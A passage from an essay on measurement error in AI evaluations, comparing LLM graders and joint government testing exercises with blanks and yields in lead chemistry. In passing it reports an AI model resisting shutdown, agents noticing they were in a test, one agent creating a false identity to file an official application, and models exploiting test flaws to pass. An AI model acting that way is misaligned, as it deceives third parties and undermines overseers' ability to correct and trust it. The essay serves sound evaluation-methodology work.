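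*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the same estimator, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it in a study of reviews of scientific papers. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items were similar. On a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were constant throughout. The blank, here the false-alarm rate, was estimated from three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent. This uncertainty has little effect if half the 65,704 pairs are similar but a large one if only a few percent are.

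A smaller calibration set can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film dataset, it had only three labelled examples for estimating the specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a poor blank can also produce a wrong rate that looks reasonable.

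### Does each model need its own blank?

Labelling is expensive, so a tester might calibrate a grader once and use the result for every model. This is valid if the grader's decisions depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on maths and biology questions, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B supplying the answers. Mistral Large was one of the graders. The table gives its yield minus its blank, the multiplier from the sabotage example:

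| Subject | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

At 0.09, a ten-point rise in Gemma's true accuracy would raise its score by less than one point. The uncertainty range also included zero, so the grader may not have distinguished Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones at all. On the biology questions, shared calibration also reversed one comparison, favouring the weaker model with high confidence. A chemist could make a similar mistake by subtracting one vessel's blank from a sample prepared in another.

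*Prediction-powered inference* avoids sharing a blank by having people label some of the model's own answers. The tester averages those labels, then adds the grader's average on all the answers minus its average on the labelled ones. Fiedler found this more stable than the older correction in simulations. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled answers differ systematically from the rest, while the older correction remains valid if the grader's error rates stay the same. The better choice depends on which assumption is safer. Labelling also takes a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. At a true rate of 0.8 percent, a person would have to read 1,000 random trajectories to find about eight bad ones.

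### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest equivalent to a comparison between laboratories comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

In late 2024, institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the three institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, initially differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and to the limit on how much text the model could write. Singapore's score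 rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

The missing points were a yield problem, since the procedure had been losing correct answers. The institutes looked for the cause, as Currie recommends when a laboratory gets the wrong result for a reference sample, instead of adding six points to Singapore's score. Unlike a reference sample, however, Llama had no certified true score. The agreement after debugging is also weaker evidence than agreement between laboratories that had not seen each other's work, because a team tends to stop looking for bugs once its number matches.

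On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the three scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompt. This was a deliberate difference in method, so debugging could not determine which score was right. The institutes first had to decide whether to measure typical or best performance.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Two language models graded the agents, and people then labelled the same trajectories. One grader disagreed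 with the people in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent.

The graders were usually more lenient than the human annotators, but both graders were stricter than them in Mandarin Chinese, so a correction based on one language could make results in another less accurate. A correction also needs separate error rates for safe and unsafe behaviour, which a disagreement rate does not provide. The human labels were imperfect too, since annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same trajectory was harmful. The organisers kept the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators, whereas the labelling form in the catalogue study displayed the grader's verdict.

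In this part of the exercise, Singapore ran all the main tests and the other institutes mostly labelled the results, so it was not quite a comparison between laboratories. It resembled one laboratory preparing and analysing every fish while colleagues elsewhere checked how it had read the instrument.

### Environment faults in the hacking tests

In the cybersecurity tests, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on simulated hacking challenges. They first ran the same baseline to check that their setups matched, then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues also searched the failed attempts on 79 of the challenges for phrases that suggest a faulty environment, such as "Service unavailable". They found such phrases in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's.

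The weaker model had far more suspicious failures. In a related set of runs, the two models succeeded 67.5 and 56.5 percent of the time. If every suspicious failure would otherwise have been a success, the scores would have been about 72 and 74 percent, reversing the ranking. That is an extreme assumption, since the models could still have solved the tasks in other ways and an error message does not prove that the error caused the failure. But in one task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py".

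Doubling one model's token limit on a harder set of challenges made almost no difference to its score, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures. It generally spent the extra tokens repeating unproductive work.

### Guidance published in 2026

The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, around the time of the Seoul meeting described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide recommends comparing automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference. It also recommends keeping full logs of both the model and the grader. It mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave and refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on agents, so it does not cover most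 cases where a scenario might create the misbehaviour. Its checks do not include a run with no model present.

Some of the guide's advice could hide errors that several testers share. It recommends standard software, such as Inspect or Moonshot, because testers who write their own are more likely to introduce bugs. That is sensible, but a bug in standard software affects everyone who uses it, as a contaminated batch of acid would affect every laboratory that bought it. The institutes in the 2024 exercise used both packages, which made a shared bug less likely. The guide also tells testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. This can reveal a badly configured model, but it encourages testers to look harder at results that disagree than at results that agree. Currie warned that certifying a reference material by consensus could be dangerous for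 a similar reason.

The National Bureau of Standards, which made the tuna reference material, is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST's draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results in January 2026. In a companion report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how difficult each question is. NIST demonstrated these on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The statistical models can show how uncertain a score is, but repeated runs through a faulty grader would still agree.

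In August NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) says that this reduces the risk that models have trained on the test data, so the programme is mainly a defence against test-set leakage. Laboratories receive chemical reference materials so that each can check its own procedure. NIST instead tests the models with a single procedure of its own, so the programme cannot reveal faults in other evaluators' procedures.

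NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request for comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves what people can do compared with, for example, an internet search. These studies include a blank by design, because some participants work without the AI system.

### Errors that subtract

Lead chemistry is a precedent for errors in both directions. Contamination can only add lead, but chemists also lost lead during analysis, so they measured yields. An AI pipeline can likewise credit a model with false successes or discard real ones.

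The special value of a low result does not carry over. Ng could treat the lowest value in an ice core as an upper limit because contamination only adds lead, but errors in an AI evaluation can raise or lower a score. Repairing the pipeline raised the Generalist agent's accuracy on HAL, while a repair to ComtradeBench reduced Llama's score to zero. In the catalogue study, the grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so its overall rate was wrong by only 4 percentage points.

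### Harness effects that do not add up

A chemist can subtract the lead that a beaker adds to a sample because the amount hardly depends on which fish the sample came from. A harness can help one model much more than another, as the comparison of GPT-5.4's sizes showed, so evaluators can't subtract the same harness correction from every model's score.

Testers can still change only the harness and see whether the result changes, which is often enough to reject a claim about the model. They can also estimate how strongly a setting affects each model. Seah and colleagues did this for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate but had no clear effect on the other's. The second model had additional limits on randomness, which may explain the difference. Applying the same temperature correction to both models would have been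 wrong for at least one.

### No model without a harness

Snow had a natural lead level before people began smelting. A model has no equivalent baseline, because it does nothing until someone gives it a prompt and some way to respond. If any effect of the prompt or the way of responding counted as contamination, every score would be contaminated and the term would be useless.

Many ordinary measurements also depend on their conditions. Water's boiling point depends on pressure, and chemists state the pressure rather than treat it as contamination. A tester can likewise report how a model performs in a particular harness without claiming to know how it would perform without one. The result becomes contaminated when the tester presents it as a property of the model alone.

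Claims about lasting tendencies need more evidence, because they imply that the behaviour would persist under different conditions. How often OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown depended so much on the prompt that neither of Palisade's figures is a general rate. To estimate one, a tester would need to sample many prompts that represent ordinary use. Choosing those prompts takes judgement, much as lead researchers had to decide which century of snow to call natural.

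### Few laws to expose a bad blank

Patterson could tell that his early zircon measurements were wrong because he could calculate from uranium decay how much lead the zircons should contain. No comparable theory predicts how many bugs a model will fix or how often it will sabotage a shutdown, so a contaminated result can look reasonable for years.

The tuna researchers had no such law either. They relied on a split sample, a control element and measured blanks, all of which AI testers can imitate. AI testers can also use some logical checks, such as confirming that an idle agent fails any task that requires an action. These checks can expose gross faults, but they would not show that a leading question had raised a misbehaviour rate from 2 percent to 5. AI testers could miss errors of that size, just as the analysts who mismeasured lead in tuna missed theirs for decades.

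### Models that recognise the test

Unlike lead atoms, models may behave differently when they are being measured. In the joint exercise, at least two English runs of one agent and five of another showed signs that the agent had noticed it was in a simulation. One agent created a false identity and used it to submit an official application, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. A model may also exploit a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task, so a flaw that hardly mattered with weaker models can produce many false passes with stronger ones.

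Lead chemistry has no remedy for a model recognising that it is being tested, and the ape-language research is a closer precedent. The network's guide asks testers to report any test awareness a model expresses, but notes that a model may be aware without saying so. Graders are less affected, because a stored trajectory cannot react to a new grader. A grader's blank and yield are therefore still meaningful even if the model recognised the test.

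Blanks for scenarios are more vulnerable. Suppose a tester compares a harmless scenario with a version that tempts the model to misbehave. If the model recognises only the tempting version as a test, it may behave well for that reason, and the comparison will hide its tendency to misbehave. The tester needs two versions that the model is about equally likely to recognise as tests.

### Cleaning away the real signal

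Removing everything suspicious from a test can also remove what the tester wanted to measure. Blocking internet access stops an agent from finding published answers but also prevents legitimate research. A safety scenario with no pressure, temptation or conflicting instructions might produce no misbehaviour in any model.

Currie described the same trade-off in chemistry. Each purification step keeps some of the wanted substance and some of the interfering ones. A good procedure keeps most of the wanted substance and removes most of the interfering ones, but no procedure does both perfectly. One method for dioxin recovered only 40 percent. A method for radioactive carbon recovered just 0.1 percent and was still usable, because the chemists could measure the loss with a stable isotope of carbon that went through the same steps.

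Heavy losses are therefore acceptable if the tester can measure them. To measure the loss in a safety scenario, the tester could train a model to misbehave and run it through the cleaned version. If that model also behaved well, the cleaning probably removed the signal. For example, DeepMind's researchers could have used a model trained to resist shutdown to check whether their replacement test could still detect resistance.

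Without a check of this kind, a lower result after cleaning is ambiguous. Cleaner samples sharply reduced Patterson's estimate of the increase in Antarctic lead. That measurement was better than the earlier one, but later work raised the estimate again.
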